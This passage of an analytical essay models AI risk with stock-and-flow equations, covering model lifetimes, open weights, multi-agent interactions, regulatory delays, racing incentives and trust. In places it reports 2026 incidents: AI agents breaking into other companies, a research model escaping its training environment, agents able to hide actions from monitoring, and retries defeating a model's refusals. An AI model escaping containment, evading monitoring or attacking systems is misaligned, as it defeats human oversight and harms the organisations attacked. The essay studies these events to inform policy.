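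If each system has a one-year lifetime, the number in use settles at 10, and the model gives about 0.9 expected incidents over ten years. If systems cannot be withdrawn, the number in use reaches 100, and the expected total over the same period is 5. The totals after one year are almost the same, so it would not be possible to tell from early data which case applies.

A model driven by releases alone might assign 0.01 incidents to each release, the number a system causes over a one-year lifetime. It would predict one incident in ten years whether systems last one year or forever. That is nearly right if they last a year, but only a fifth of the true number if they last forever. The error gets worse if releases then stop, because the model would predict no further incidents, while in fact a halt ends transition risk but not state risk. Ten systems with one-year lifetimes would cause another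 0.1 incidents in total, and 100 permanent ones would cause one every year.

Even a small share of permanent systems matters. If one release in ten is permanent and the rest last a year on average, permanent systems outnumber the temporary ones after about nine years. By the end of the tenth year, the permanent systems have caused 38 per cent of all incidents.

### When new systems are safer

Suppose companies learn to make new systems ten times safer, with 0.001 incidents per system-year. The old systems don't disappear at once. In a fleet of constant size with a one-year average lifetime, a fraction $e^{-t}$ of them is still in use after $t$ years, so the risk as a share of its former level is

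$$e^{-t} + 0.1\,(1 - e^{-t}).$$

The fleet's risk is still 43 per cent of its old level after one year, 22 per cent after two and 11 per cent after five. These figures assume that every system has the same chance of being withdrawn each month, regardless of age. If companies instead withdrew each system exactly one year after release, the last old system would be gone after a year and the risk would be down to 10 per cent. A modeller therefore needs to know the systems' ages as well as their average lifetime.

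When nobody can recall the copies of an old system, their risk remains. Releasing safer systems then slows the growth of total risk but can't reduce it. In the example without withdrawals, 100 old systems cause one incident a year, and adding ten safer systems raises that to 1.01.

Old copies matter less if new systems are more dangerous, as they might be while capability is growing quickly. If no systems were withdrawn for ten years and the incident rate of new releases doubled every year, the latest year's releases would account for about half of the incidents in the tenth year, compared with a tenth if the rate stayed constant.

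### How hosted models leave

Companies run many leading models on their own servers and can switch them off. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* gives enough dates to fill in the stock equation for one company. At the start of 2026, customers could use ten Claude models on Anthropic's own platforms. By early December, the company had released 16 more and retired 8, leaving 18, some available only to selected customers.

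The models that Anthropic retired in 2026 had been available for 12 to 25 months. According to an Anthropic support page, deprecation, the announcement that precedes retirement, usually comes about a year after release. If the company kept releasing models at its 2026 pace and each stayed available for 14 months, the number available would settle at about 20.

OpenAI scheduled GPT-5 for shutdown in December 2026, 16 months after its release, and the August 2024 version of GPT-4o for January 2027, after 29 months. It promises at least six months' notice for its generally available models, but can act faster if safety requires it. Some customers may be able to keep using a model after its shutdown by paying for dedicated capacity. Withdrawal can also be partial. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, but software developers could still use it, according to the company's *Retiring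 GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

Companies set these lifetimes mostly for business reasons. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains that the company retires models because of the cost and complexity of keeping them available. Cheaper hosting could therefore lengthen lifetimes, and doubling the lifetime would double the base if the release rate stayed the same. Retired models could also return, since Anthropic preserves their weights (the numbers that define a trained model) and hopes to make past models public again.

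### Weights that anyone can download

Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can download, run and modify the models. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, contrast two releases by OpenAI. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, then restored the previous version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month, because it cannot delete the copies that others already hold.

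The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the host of a closed model can give a fix to every user, while the developer of an open model can't ensure that users adopt it. Suppose an update makes a model ten times safer. If the model is hosted, the risk drops to 10 per cent of its old level as soon as the company installs the update. If the model is open and users update 60 per cent of the downloaded copies, the risk drops only to 46 per cent. People who want to misuse the model have no reason to install the update.

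Most people who download a model will probably move to better ones, so the number of copies in use that could cause accidents may shrink even though the weights remain available. Deliberate misuse depends more on availability, since an attacker needs only one copy.

Open models therefore have a much longer lifetime in the equation, but they have usually been less capable than the best closed ones. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), measures this gap for hacking skills by comparing open models with the closed models that had performed similarly some months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects other estimates of the gap.

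| Ability | Open models tested | Months behind closed models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | Up to October 2025 | About 3 | Epoch AI |
| Overall | January to May 2026 | 4 | Epoch AI |
| Cyber | Released January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 | AISI |
| Cyber | Leading models in mid-2026 | 4 to 7 | AISI |
| Cyber | Leading model in October 2026 | 6 to 7 | Epoch AI |

The two organizations use different tests, so the last two rows don't show that the gap has widened. But in all five rows the gap is shorter than the typical lifetime of a hosted model. By the time a company retires a model, an open model with similar abilities may have been available for months. For example, Anthropic plans to retire Claude Opus 4.5 in January 2027. The open model GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, came out in June 2026 and did about as well in AISI's longer simulated attacks. Retiring Opus 4.5 will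 therefore reduce the base by one system without removing the ability to carry out such attacks.

AISI warns that its results don't extend to other abilities, and that open models might not repeat the large jump that closed ones made in April 2026. Safeguards also did little to hinder the tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, but a few retries got past the refusal. If the tenfold improvement in the earlier example came from safeguards that users can remove, it would apply to hosted models much more than to open ones.

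### What nobody counts

Using the equation requires the number of systems in use and the number of incidents each causes per year, but neither is known for AI as a whole. Eighteen Claude models could be running as thousands or millions of copies at once, depending on demand and computing power. Downloads are a flow, so they don't show how many systems are in use, and one person can download the same model many times. There seems to be no public total for the AI agents in use or the hours they run.

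Some of the best public counts of deployed AI systems cover computers running Ollama, a program for using open models on one's own hardware. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* describes the security company's search, with Censys, for such computers reachable from the internet. Over 293 days, the search found 175,000 in 130 countries, and nearly half could call tools, meaning that the AI could operate other software (The Hacker News, 2026).

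That figure counts every machine seen during the period. Counts at a single time are much lower. *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (LeakIX, 2026) reports about 12,000 for February, and *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* (insecurestack) reports about 25,000 for April. If the methods were comparable and the stock steady, a machine would stay visible for only three to seven weeks on average. But the methods differ, and a cumulative count may include a machine twice if its address changes. A machine that is no longer visible may also still be running behind a firewall.

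Developers can't fill these gaps by watching their own models. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that there is no central place from which to observe downloaded copies, and calls monitoring after release underdeveloped. It suggests indirect evidence, such as misuse of similar hosted models, published modified versions, and shared incident reports. These can reveal new kinds of misuse, but they don't provide the number of system-years needed to calculate a rate.

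### Many systems below the threshold

Companies' safety policies usually judge one model at a time. The first version of Anthropic's policy defined a catastrophe as something an AI model directly causes. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*, objects that a family of models could together exceed the threshold for catastrophic risk even if each model is below it.

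A limit on the hazard rate of each model doesn't limit the total hazard rate unless something also limits the number of models in use. Suppose a regulator accepts any model with a hazard rate below 0.1 per cent a year, and every model has a rate of 0.08 per cent. The rates add, so ten models together have a hazard rate of 0.8 per cent a year and 100 have a rate of 8 per cent, although every model complies with the rule.

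Models can also supply abilities that other models lack. An attacker might give the hard but innocent-looking steps of a task to a capable model that refuses harmful requests, and the rest to a weaker one that doesn't refuse. An old open model with its safeguards removed could serve as the weaker model for years. The *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) framework describes a related possibility, in which specialised agents acquire a dangerous joint capability just by interacting. Kasirzadeh suggests simulating how models behave together, but cautions against relying on simulations alone because the results may not carry over to the real world.

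### Interactions and the 2010 flash crash

Incidents can grow faster than the number of systems if some of them come from interactions. In the simplest case, every pair of systems can cause an incident, at a rate $b$ per year:

$$\text{incidents per year} = aS + b\,\frac{S(S-1)}{2}.$$

If $a$ stays at 0.01 and $b$ is 0.001, ten systems form 45 pairs and cause about 0.15 incidents a year. A hundred systems form 4,950 pairs and cause about 6, so ten times as many systems cause roughly 40 times as many incidents. Over ten years, the total is 1.3 incidents if each system is withdrawn after one year and 21 if none are withdrawn. When only single systems cause incidents, these totals are 0.9 and 5.

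Real systems don't all interact with one another. If each interacted with only four others, however large the base became, there would be $2S$ interacting pairs, and incidents would again grow in proportion to the base. How fast incidents grow therefore depends on how the number of connections grows with the base. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, expect networks of AI agents to be larger, faster and more densely connected than networks of people. *Institutional AI* (2026) argues that dense connections speed up both coordination and contagion, while sparse ones limit contagion but make it harder for a group to correct its errors.

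Connections between systems can also make each incident larger. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment in which one manipulated image spread harmful instructions through a network of up to a million agents. The number of steps this took grew only with the logarithm of the number of agents. If infected agents double at each step, about 10 steps reach a thousand agents and 20 reach a million. Diseases spread through the same reinforcing loop, and people would have little extra time to stop it in a much larger network.

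Systems can fail together even if they never communicate, because many of them use the same few underlying models. Suppose each of 100 systems has a 1 per cent chance of failing in a year. If the failures are independent, an average of one system fails each year, and the chance that all fail is negligible. If the failures all result from the same hidden flaw, there is a 1 per cent chance each year that all 100 systems fail at once. The expected number of failures, and therefore $aS$, is the same in both cases, but the second is far more likely to cause a catastrophe.

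The best-known example of fast automated systems interacting badly is the crash of 6 May 2010, when the US stock market lost about 1 trillion dollars in value in 15 minutes. Trading volume was almost eight times as high as at the same time the day before. Trading algorithms reacted to price movements, their trades moved prices further, and other algorithms reacted to the new prices. Later research found that high-frequency algorithms contributed to the crash by exploiting temporary imbalances in the market, although they did not start it. A risk estimate that multiplies the number of algorithms by an incident rate for each one would leave out this feedback loop.

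A temporary halt to trading slowed the flash crash. Hammond and colleagues suggest similar forced pauses for AI agents in critical settings, as well as limits on how many agents may interact. They caution that researchers have studied unstable dynamics mainly in small, abstract games with simple systems, and that as of early 2025 they knew of no chaotic behaviour among the most advanced AI systems. The flash crash shows that such loops can occur in practice, but it does not give a value of $b$ for today's agents.

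### Experience and defences

Using AI systems also has benefits that accumulate. Developers learn more about how systems fail with each year of operation, and people can use AI to find and repair weaknesses. Experience, repairs and defences are also stocks, and they may lower the incident rate as the number of deployed systems grows.

Let $E$ be the total number of system-years so far, so that $dE/dt = S$, and suppose the incident rate is $0.01/(1+E/50)$. It then falls by half after 50 system-years. Adding up incidents gives

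$$\text{total incidents} = 0.5\,\ln\!\left(1+\frac{E}{50}\right).$$

If each system is withdrawn after one year, ten years of deployment add up to 90 system-years and 0.5 expected incidents. If no systems are withdrawn, the totals are 500 system-years and 1.2 expected incidents, instead of 5. Without withdrawals, the expected number of incidents per year peaks at about 0.16 in the fourth year and falls to 0.09 by the tenth, even though the number of deployed systems keeps growing. Withdrawing systems still reduces the total number of incidents, but by much less than before.

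The example assumes that lessons reach every system, including old ones. That is reasonable for a hosted model but not for downloaded copies whose owners ignore updates. Defences outside the AI, such as more secure software in hospitals and banks, can protect against copies that nobody can recall. For open models, these defences seem to me more important than further improvements to the models themselves.

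AI already helps defend computer systems. OpenAI's *Changelog* for November 2026 includes GPT-6 Cyber, a model for investigating software vulnerabilities and checking repairs. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes the company's head, Clem Delangue, arguing that a defence that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the article, considers this overstated because criminals can change tactics within a week, which is faster than a hospital can adapt.

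The disagreement is partly about delays. AISI regards the gap between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare, using the best closed models before attackers get open models with similar abilities. Suppose defenders fix 10 per cent of the remaining weaknesses each month. They would fix 52 per cent during a seven-month gap and 34 per cent during a four-month gap. If each repair takes two months to reach users, the shares repaired for users before the gap ends fall to 41 and 19 per cent. Repairs can also help attackers during that delay. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that an open model could use published security fixes for a web browser to work out how to attack people who had not yet received them.

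## Incidents, public pressure and regulation as a brake

After an attack, defenders can repair their software, and society can also slow the development of the next AI system. More capable AI causes more harm, people notice the harm, their concern puts pressure on politicians, and the politicians pass rules that slow development. This is a balancing loop because the last step counteracts the first. A forecast that extrapolates from past AI progress along a fixed curve omits this reaction.

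Even when a model includes the loop, it may be too weak or too slow to act as a brake. Suppose each of its five links passes on 80 per cent of a change and takes two months. Because the losses compound and the delays add up, only 33 per cent of the original change reaches the developers, after ten months. Removing one link raises the share to 41 per cent and shortens the delay to eight months. If the public instead reacts twice as strongly at one link, the share rises to 66 per cent, but the delay stays at ten months.

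### A model for pausing AI

A team at the 2026 AI Safety Camp, a research programme, built a system dynamics model of this loop for activists and policymakers. The model has three nested layers. The innermost layer, Reality, contains technical progress and the AI market. The Perception layer contains the harms people experience now and those they expect later. In the Response layer, public concern, activism and industry influence shape domestic and international rules, which limit growth in the Reality layer.

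Four loops run through these layers. The first combines the research loop and the economic loop. In the second, safety researchers use better AI to improve their control over it, although more powerful systems are also harder to control. The third is the brake, in which growing capability causes both present harm and a loss of control, public grievance rises, and regulation follows. In the fourth, activists speed up the step from harm to regulation, while companies with a stake in AI obstruct it.

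Every quantity runs on a scale from 0 to 1. A capability of 1 means full artificial general intelligence, at which point many of the model's assumptions fail. The common scale keeps the arithmetic simple, but it is hard to say what a grievance of 0.6 would mean. The model also replaces separate incidents with a smooth incident rate, which could hide important swings in political pressure. One major incident every two years produces steady, moderate pressure in the model, but in practice there might be little pressure for two years and then a few weeks in which a law could pass.

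The team's main finding is that the path from capability to regulation has many steps, each with its own loss and delay. The team therefore recommends measures that skip or shorten a step. A transparency law such as the proposed AI Risk Evaluation Act in the United States could help a great deal if it let the government respond sooner to the next incident, even though the law may look too mild to matter. The team considers amplification even more important, such as the public reacting more strongly than an incident seems to warrant, or politicians acting before voters ask them to.

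These conclusions are about the loops the team chose to include, and they don't rest on measured values. The team revised the model's logic whenever a result seemed implausible, so the plausibility of the final results is not evidence for them. The team also has not yet varied the parameters systematically to see which results hold.

### How strong the brake must be

The most precise result comes from a smaller model with two stocks, capacity and the limiter. Capacity reinforces its own growth, and the limiter represents everything that restrains that growth. In this model, the outcome depends on how quickly the gap between the two stocks produces new restraint, compared with how quickly capacity grows. Other values, such as the starting level of capacity, affect only the timing and the level at which growth stops.

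The team describes this result in words. The equations here are a reconstruction that reproduces it. Let $C$ be capacity, $L$ the limiter and $G = C - L$ the gap. Then

$$\frac{dC}{dt} = aG, \qquad \frac{dL}{dt} = cG, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{dG}{dt} = (a-c)\,G.$$

The constant $a$ is the growth rate of capacity without restraint, and $c$ is the rate at which the gap turns into restraint. If $c$ is below $a$, the gap keeps widening and capacity grows exponentially. If they are equal, the gap stays constant and capacity grows linearly. If $c$ is above $a$, the gap shrinks towards zero and capacity levels off at $C_0 + aG_0/(c-a)$, where $C_0$ and $G_0$ are the starting values.

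In the table, capacity starts at 1, the limiter starts at 0, and capacity without restraint doubles every four months.

| Strength of response | Capacity after 12 months | After 24 months | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, $c=0$ | 8.0 | 64 | Exponential growth |
| Half the growth rate, $c=0.5a$ | 4.7 | 15 | Slower exponential growth |
| Equal to the growth rate, $c=a$ | 3.1 | 5.2 | Growth in a straight line |
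| Twice the growth rate, $c=2a$ | 1.9 | 2.0 | Levels off at 2 |

A response of half the required strength makes capacity after two years three quarters lower than it would be with no response. Observers might reasonably call the policy a success because of this large effect, although capacity would still be growing exponentially.

### How late it can be

These equations assume that everyone knows the size of the gap at once. Suppose instead that the response depends on a perceived gap $P$, which catches up with the true one after an average delay of $T$:

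$$\frac{dP}{dt} = \frac{G-P}{T}, \qquad \frac{dL}{dt} = cP, \qquad \frac{dG}{dt} = aG - cP.$$

A system of this kind settles down only if the matrix of its coefficients has a negative trace and a positive determinant. Here the trace is $a - 1/T$ and the determinant is $(c-a)/T$, so the two conditions are

$$c > a \qquad\text{and}\qquad T < \frac{1}{a}.$$

The second condition doesn't contain $c$, so if the information arrives too late, no response can stabilise growth, however strong. If rules also take time to come into force, the sum of the two average delays must be below $1/a$.

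The length of tasks that AI models can complete, as measured by METR, has doubled roughly every four months since 2023. If capacity grew at that pace, $1/a$ would be about six months, and a two-month doubling time would cut it to about three. Any loop that speeds up AI progress therefore shortens the time in which the brake must act.

The next table shows what happens with the four-month doubling time and a response twice as strong as the growth rate, starting before anyone has perceived a gap.

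| Average delay | Month when the gap first closes | Capacity at that time | Size of each later swing compared with the one before |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Never quite closes | Approaches 2.0 | No swings |
| 3 months | 11 | 2.4 | One third |
| 8 months | 16 | 4.5 | 1.7 times |
| 12 months | 22 | 7.4 | 3.6 times |

As with the plant managers who used old headcounts, the correction continues after the gap has closed, so the gap becomes negative and capacity shrinks. It is unclear what a negative gap would mean for AI, since strict rules don't make engineers forget how to build a system. If capacity stopped growing once the gap closed, and the rules stayed in place, growth in this example would end even with a 12-month delay, though at almost four times the level reached without a delay. With a weaker response the gap might never close. For example, if the delay is 12 months and the response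 is only 10 per cent stronger than the growth rate, capacity grows without limit.

A late regulatory response leaves a higher level of capability in place, and making the response stronger doesn't fully make up for the delay. This lesson is more robust than the six-month figure, which comes from a linear illustration and isn't a deadline after which regulation becomes useless. Task length is also only a stand-in for whatever the rules have to contain, since a system that completes tasks twice as long isn't necessarily twice as dangerous or twice as hard to regulate.

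### Delays observed in 2026

The incidents of 2026 give some idea of how long real responses take. In May and June, OpenAI began the training runs that led to the July attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face detected the intrusion about a week before OpenAI announced on 21 July that its AI was responsible, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. OpenAI restricted the use of its most advanced models in research straight away. In mid-August it disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) for models it intended to release. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company kept its largest planned run on hold while smaller ones continued. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August.

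The attack was not the only cause of that pause. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* also mentions early evidence that the forthcoming Astra model might reach OpenAI's highest category of hacking ability. A modeller who attributed the whole pause to the attack would overestimate how strongly companies react to harm.

The second pause came more quickly. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) describes how an internal research model found a gap in the filtering of internet addresses and escaped a restricted training environment on 20 September. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and set teams of AI agents to look for other ways out. The agents found previously unknown software flaws. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes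 the company's statement that training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. The public learned of the restart on 23 October.

| Starting point | Response | Time between them |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face, July 2026 | OpenAI discloses a two-week training pause, 18 August | About five weeks, with some restrictions at once |
| An OpenAI research model escapes, 20 September 2026 | OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models | Less than a day or so |
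| Google's Gemini breaks into three companies, May 2026 | Google reports the attacks, 18 September | About four months |
| Illinois enacts SB 315, July 2026 | The law's audits begin, 2028 | At least 17 months |
| OpenAI releases ChatGPT, November 2022 | California passes SB 53, a transparency law, September 2025 | 34 months |

The rows cover different parts of the loop, so their durations aren't directly comparable. The Google row measures only how long the public took to find out, and the Illinois row only how long a finished law takes to have an effect. Still, the companies reacted well within six months, while the legal responses took far longer. Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* uses the California example to question whether legislators could pass binding rules in less than a year, when a fairly light law took almost three. Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had himself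 complained about this mismatch in speed. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* that needs a whole day to say hello.

Information doesn't always reach those who need it. Google disclosed the May attacks only after the *Wall Street Journal* asked about them. In October, METR and Redwood Research reported that agents inside OpenAI could have used one weakness to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. Such a failure would lengthen $T$ without anyone noticing. OpenAI said it had since fixed every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

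### Pauses and waiting periods

The two OpenAI pauses came quickly but were short. Eleven days is about 9 per cent of a four-month doubling time. In the capacity-limiter model, a pause temporarily sets $a$ to zero, and growth then resumes at its old rate. The lasting benefit depends on what people add to the limiter during the pause, such as software repairs and better monitoring.

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the first and longest stage of training for its next model from November until at least January. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports his statement that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one had prompted the decision. If capability doubles every four months, a six-week delay would leave it about 21 per cent lower on any given date than it would otherwise have been. The real effect is probably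 smaller, because Anthropic is continuing its smaller research projects and expects them to make up some of the lost time. As of early December the pause was still in effect, and Amodei had said he would extend it if security had not improved enough by January.

Anthropic used the time to fix more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its internal systems. It also moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety, monitoring and related work, and was transferring more than 100 other employees (UA.News, *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence*, 2026).

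Amodei also announced that, after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research that makes later models more capable. This sets a minimum generation time for the research loop. If a round now takes six months, the wait lengthens it by only 8 per cent, but it would matter more if rounds became very short. Suppose the rest of each round took no time and each round doubled capability. A 14-day wait would still allow 26 rounds a year, enough to multiply capability by about 67 million. A 60-day wait would allow six rounds and a 64-fold increase, and a 90-day wait would allow four rounds and a 16-fold increase.

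Amodei himself recommends 60 to 90 days. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) attributes the difference to investors pressing AI companies to release models quickly and not fall behind. Anthropic had gone public 11 days before the announcement.

### Competition

A company that slows down may lose customers to one that doesn't. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two firms would slow down anyway, purely to protect their own profits. Each firm chooses a speed between zero and a maximum. A safety threshold, which represents safety research and the readiness of institutions, advances at a fraction $g$ of the maximum speed. Whenever the leading firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits forever. This is state risk, so a firm that pauses above the threshold remains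 in danger until the threshold catches up.

A firm's profit grows at rate $\alpha$ when it develops at full speed and shrinks at rate $\beta$ when its rival develops at full speed. If both advance together with the safety threshold, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing, profits grow at $g(\alpha-\beta)$ without any risk. If both race, profits grow at $\alpha-\beta$ until a disaster occurs. Three outcomes are possible when the hazard rate above the threshold is a constant $\lambda$.

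| Hazard rate | What self-interested firms do | Example with $\alpha=0.3$, $\beta=0.2$, $g=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| $\lambda < (1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$ | Race | Below 5% a year |
| Between the two limits | Race or pace, depending on what each expects of the other | 5% to 15% a year |
| $\lambda > (1-g)\alpha$ | Pace, because always racing no longer pays | Above 15% a year |

Faster safety progress reduces the danger and also lowers the hazard rate at which firms are willing to pace, because they give up less growth by pacing. If $g$ rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the limits in the example drop to 2 and 6 per cent.

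Fast-growing profits have the opposite effect. AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year, which corresponds to a continuous growth rate of 1.1. If profits grew at that rate while both firms raced, and $g$ were 0.5, the lower limit would be 0.55 a year. The firms would then race unless the chance of disaster within a year exceeded 42 per cent. That is an extreme case, since revenue isn't profit and no industry can triple every year for long. The firms in the model also care only about lost profits, and executives who also valued human lives would hold back sooner. But the calculation shows why companies may keep racing even when the danger to the public is far too high.

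Between the two limits, restraint also depends on how soon each firm can see what the other is doing. A firm that secretly races builds up a lead before its rival finds out. In the example, with profits discounted at 15 per cent a year and a hazard rate of 10 per cent, the firms would keep pacing if they could observe each other's progress within 5.8 years. At a hazard rate of 6 per cent they would have to observe it within one year, and at 5 per cent any lag would be too long. If all the rates were ten times as high, these times would be a tenth as long.

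Fudenberg and Koh conclude that independent evaluators working inside the companies could make restraint easier by shortening the lag. Anthropic agreed in October to have METR evaluate its models and safety practices. In this version of the theory, however, a model creates risk only once a company deploys it. The Hugging Face attack came from an internal model that OpenAI had never planned to release, so hidden development can endanger everybody before any rival can react.

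### An experiment with a two-player race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a similar situation. They paired online participants, each of whom played a company in a technological race. In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and also paid more immediately. After the fifth round, each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end received 100 points, worth 2 pounds, and players who tied split the prize.

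A winner who had always chosen Unsafe lost all earnings from the race with a probability of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group, and one who had chosen it half the time faced half that probability. The table shows the expected earnings, in points, of players who make the same choice in every round, and what the participants chose from the second round on.

| Maximum risk | Both always safe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Both always unsafe | Safe against an unsafe rival | Actual share of unsafe choices |
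|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 61 | 5 | 64.0% |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 27 | 5 | 55.8% |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 7 | 5 | 56.4% |

At a maximum risk of 60 or 90 per cent, each player's best choice is to match its rival. Two unsafe players would both earn far more if they switched to Safe together, but a player who switches alone earns less. A credible agreement to play Safe therefore helps both sides, and each has an interest in keeping it.

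The results cover 338 participants in 172 pairs. Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that participants would play more safely at 90 per cent than at 60, and that their general willingness to take risks would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. Participants did choose Unsafe more often in the 10 per cent group, which the researchers added after seeing how the first participants had behaved.

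An exploratory analysis found that the odds of an unsafe choice were roughly twice as high if the rival had just made one. That would be a reinforcing loop, in which each company's shortcuts encourage the other's. But the pattern may also have arisen because some pairs contained two daring people. In a second analysis, which allowed for such differences, the odds were only about a third higher, and the result fell just short of statistical significance.

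The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker still. Participants who had fallen behind chose Unsafe more often only if both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, and this result was significant in only one of the two full analyses. After a participant's own unsafe choice, the estimated effect was in the opposite direction. The degree of competition was also the same in all three groups, so the experiment can't show that competition makes people less careful. Only the winner could suffer losses, whereas a real catastrophe would harm people who had no part in the race.

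### Lobbying

The AI Safety Camp team describes another reinforcing loop that works against the brake. As AI companies grow, more of the economy depends on them and they have more money to lobby against a pause, which can allow them to keep growing. Voluntary commitments can have a similar effect if politicians conclude from them that binding rules are unnecessary. Companies may also define safety so narrowly that it covers only minor problems. In the team's view, how well these tactics work depends on which story dominates public debate. When people see AI mainly as a contest between countries, safety gets less attention.

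In the capacity-limiter model, lobbying lowers $c$. Suppose the response starts at twice the growth rate but weakens in inverse proportion to capacity, so that $c = 2a/C$. Ignoring the perception delay and dividing the equation for the gap by the one for capacity gives

$$\frac{dG}{dC} = 1 - \frac{2}{C}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad G = C - 2\ln C,$$

if capacity and the gap both start at 1. The gap shrinks for about eight months, to 0.61, by which time capacity has doubled. It then starts to widen again and never closes. Without lobbying, capacity would have levelled off at 2. To close the gap despite lobbying, the response would have to start at about 2.7 times the growth rate. A model that treated political will as constant would miss this reversal, and the early figures would seem to support it.

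### Voluntary restraint and overshoot

Some people think companies and markets can provide enough of a brake by themselves, and the events of 2026 give this view some support. OpenAI stopped training within a day or so of the September escape, much faster than any legislature could have acted, and Anthropic postponed a model before anything had gone wrong. A company whose AI attacks other firms also risks lawsuits and losing customers. Fudenberg and Koh show that restraint without government is possible in theory if the danger to profits is high enough and visible to both sides.

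However, the companies decided for themselves how long to pause and what to exempt, and both have acknowledged that slowing down puts them at a competitive disadvantage. Amodei argues that voluntary measures aren't enough because only a law can make everyone comply. He wants companies to assess risks before each new training run, and the government or licensed organisations to test models before release, with the power to block dangerous ones. Such tests would work only if people trusted the testers, but they would shorten the loop considerably, because regulators could act on a warning instead of waiting for harm, public anger and a new law.

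Rules can also go too far. Fudenberg and Koh cite Cory Doctorow and Ben Horowitz among the critics who warn that government intervention could mainly protect established companies and their profits. A large company can afford auditors and security teams more easily than a new competitor, so a proposal from Anthropic or OpenAI deserves scrutiny on this point even if its safety case is sound. Amodei rejects a complete stop to AI development, partly because he fears authoritarian states would then build advanced AI first.

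In the equations, when perceiving the gap and putting rules into force each take two months on average, growth settles down only if the response is between 1 and about 2.5 times as strong as the growth rate. A stronger response produces growing swings between strict and lax rules. The amplification that the AI Safety Camp team recommends could therefore backfire if the delays remained. Shortening the delays is safer because it widens the range of response strengths that work.

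In the United States, the regulation in this loop has so far come mainly from the states. Congress could replace their laws with a single federal one, so that companies would not have to follow different rules in each state. Amodei argues that a federal law should mostly set a minimum and leave states free to go further. If it set a maximum instead, a state that wanted to respond to the next incident would have to wait for Congress.

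## Trust and safety capacity

The capacity-limiter model used one number for how strongly society responds to growing AI capability. In practice, that response depends on stocks that can run down, such as trust and safety capacity. A regulator that few people trust will have trouble enforcing its rules, and a company that has lost its experienced safety staff may be unable to follow them even if it wants to.

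### Trust as a stock

Trust builds up slowly through experience, and one scandal can destroy much of it. To represent this, put trust $T$ on a scale from 0 to 1 and let it regain a fixed share of the shortfall each year:

$$\frac{dT}{dt} = g\,(1-T), \qquad\text{and at each scandal } T \text{ drops to } (1-f)\,T.$$

Here $g$ is the recovery rate and $f$ is the fraction of trust that a scandal destroys. If $g$ is 0.1, it takes about seven years to regain half of what was lost.

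The following example is illustrative, and its numbers are invented. Suppose the institutions that limit AI restrain it more effectively when people trust them, so that the gap between capability and its limits changes at the rate $0.5 - T$ per year. This is the gap equation of the capacity-limiter model, with trust as the strength of the response. At full trust the gap shrinks. A scandal then cuts trust from 1 to 0.2, and trust recovers towards 1 at 10 per cent of the shortfall a year. If the gap starts at $G_0$, its size after $t$ years is

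$$G(t) = G_0\,\exp\!\left[-0.5\,t + 8\left(1-e^{-0.1t}\right)\right].$$

The gap grows until trust is back at 0.5, which takes 4.7 years. By then the gap has nearly doubled, and it doesn't return to its original size until the eleventh year. If a model instead treats the loss as a one-year event, with trust staying at 0.2 for a year and then returning to 1, the gap after 4.7 years is 0.21 of its starting size, a ninth of what it is in the first model at that point.

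| How trust recovers | Gap grows for | Largest gap (start = 1) | Gap after 4.7 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completely, after one year | 1 year | 1.35 | 0.21 |
| 50% of the shortfall a year | 0.9 years | 1.14 | 0.41 |
| 20% a year | 2.4 years | 1.38 | 1.09 |
| 10% a year | 4.7 years | 1.92 | 1.92 |
| 5% a year | 9.4 years | 3.67 | 2.72 |

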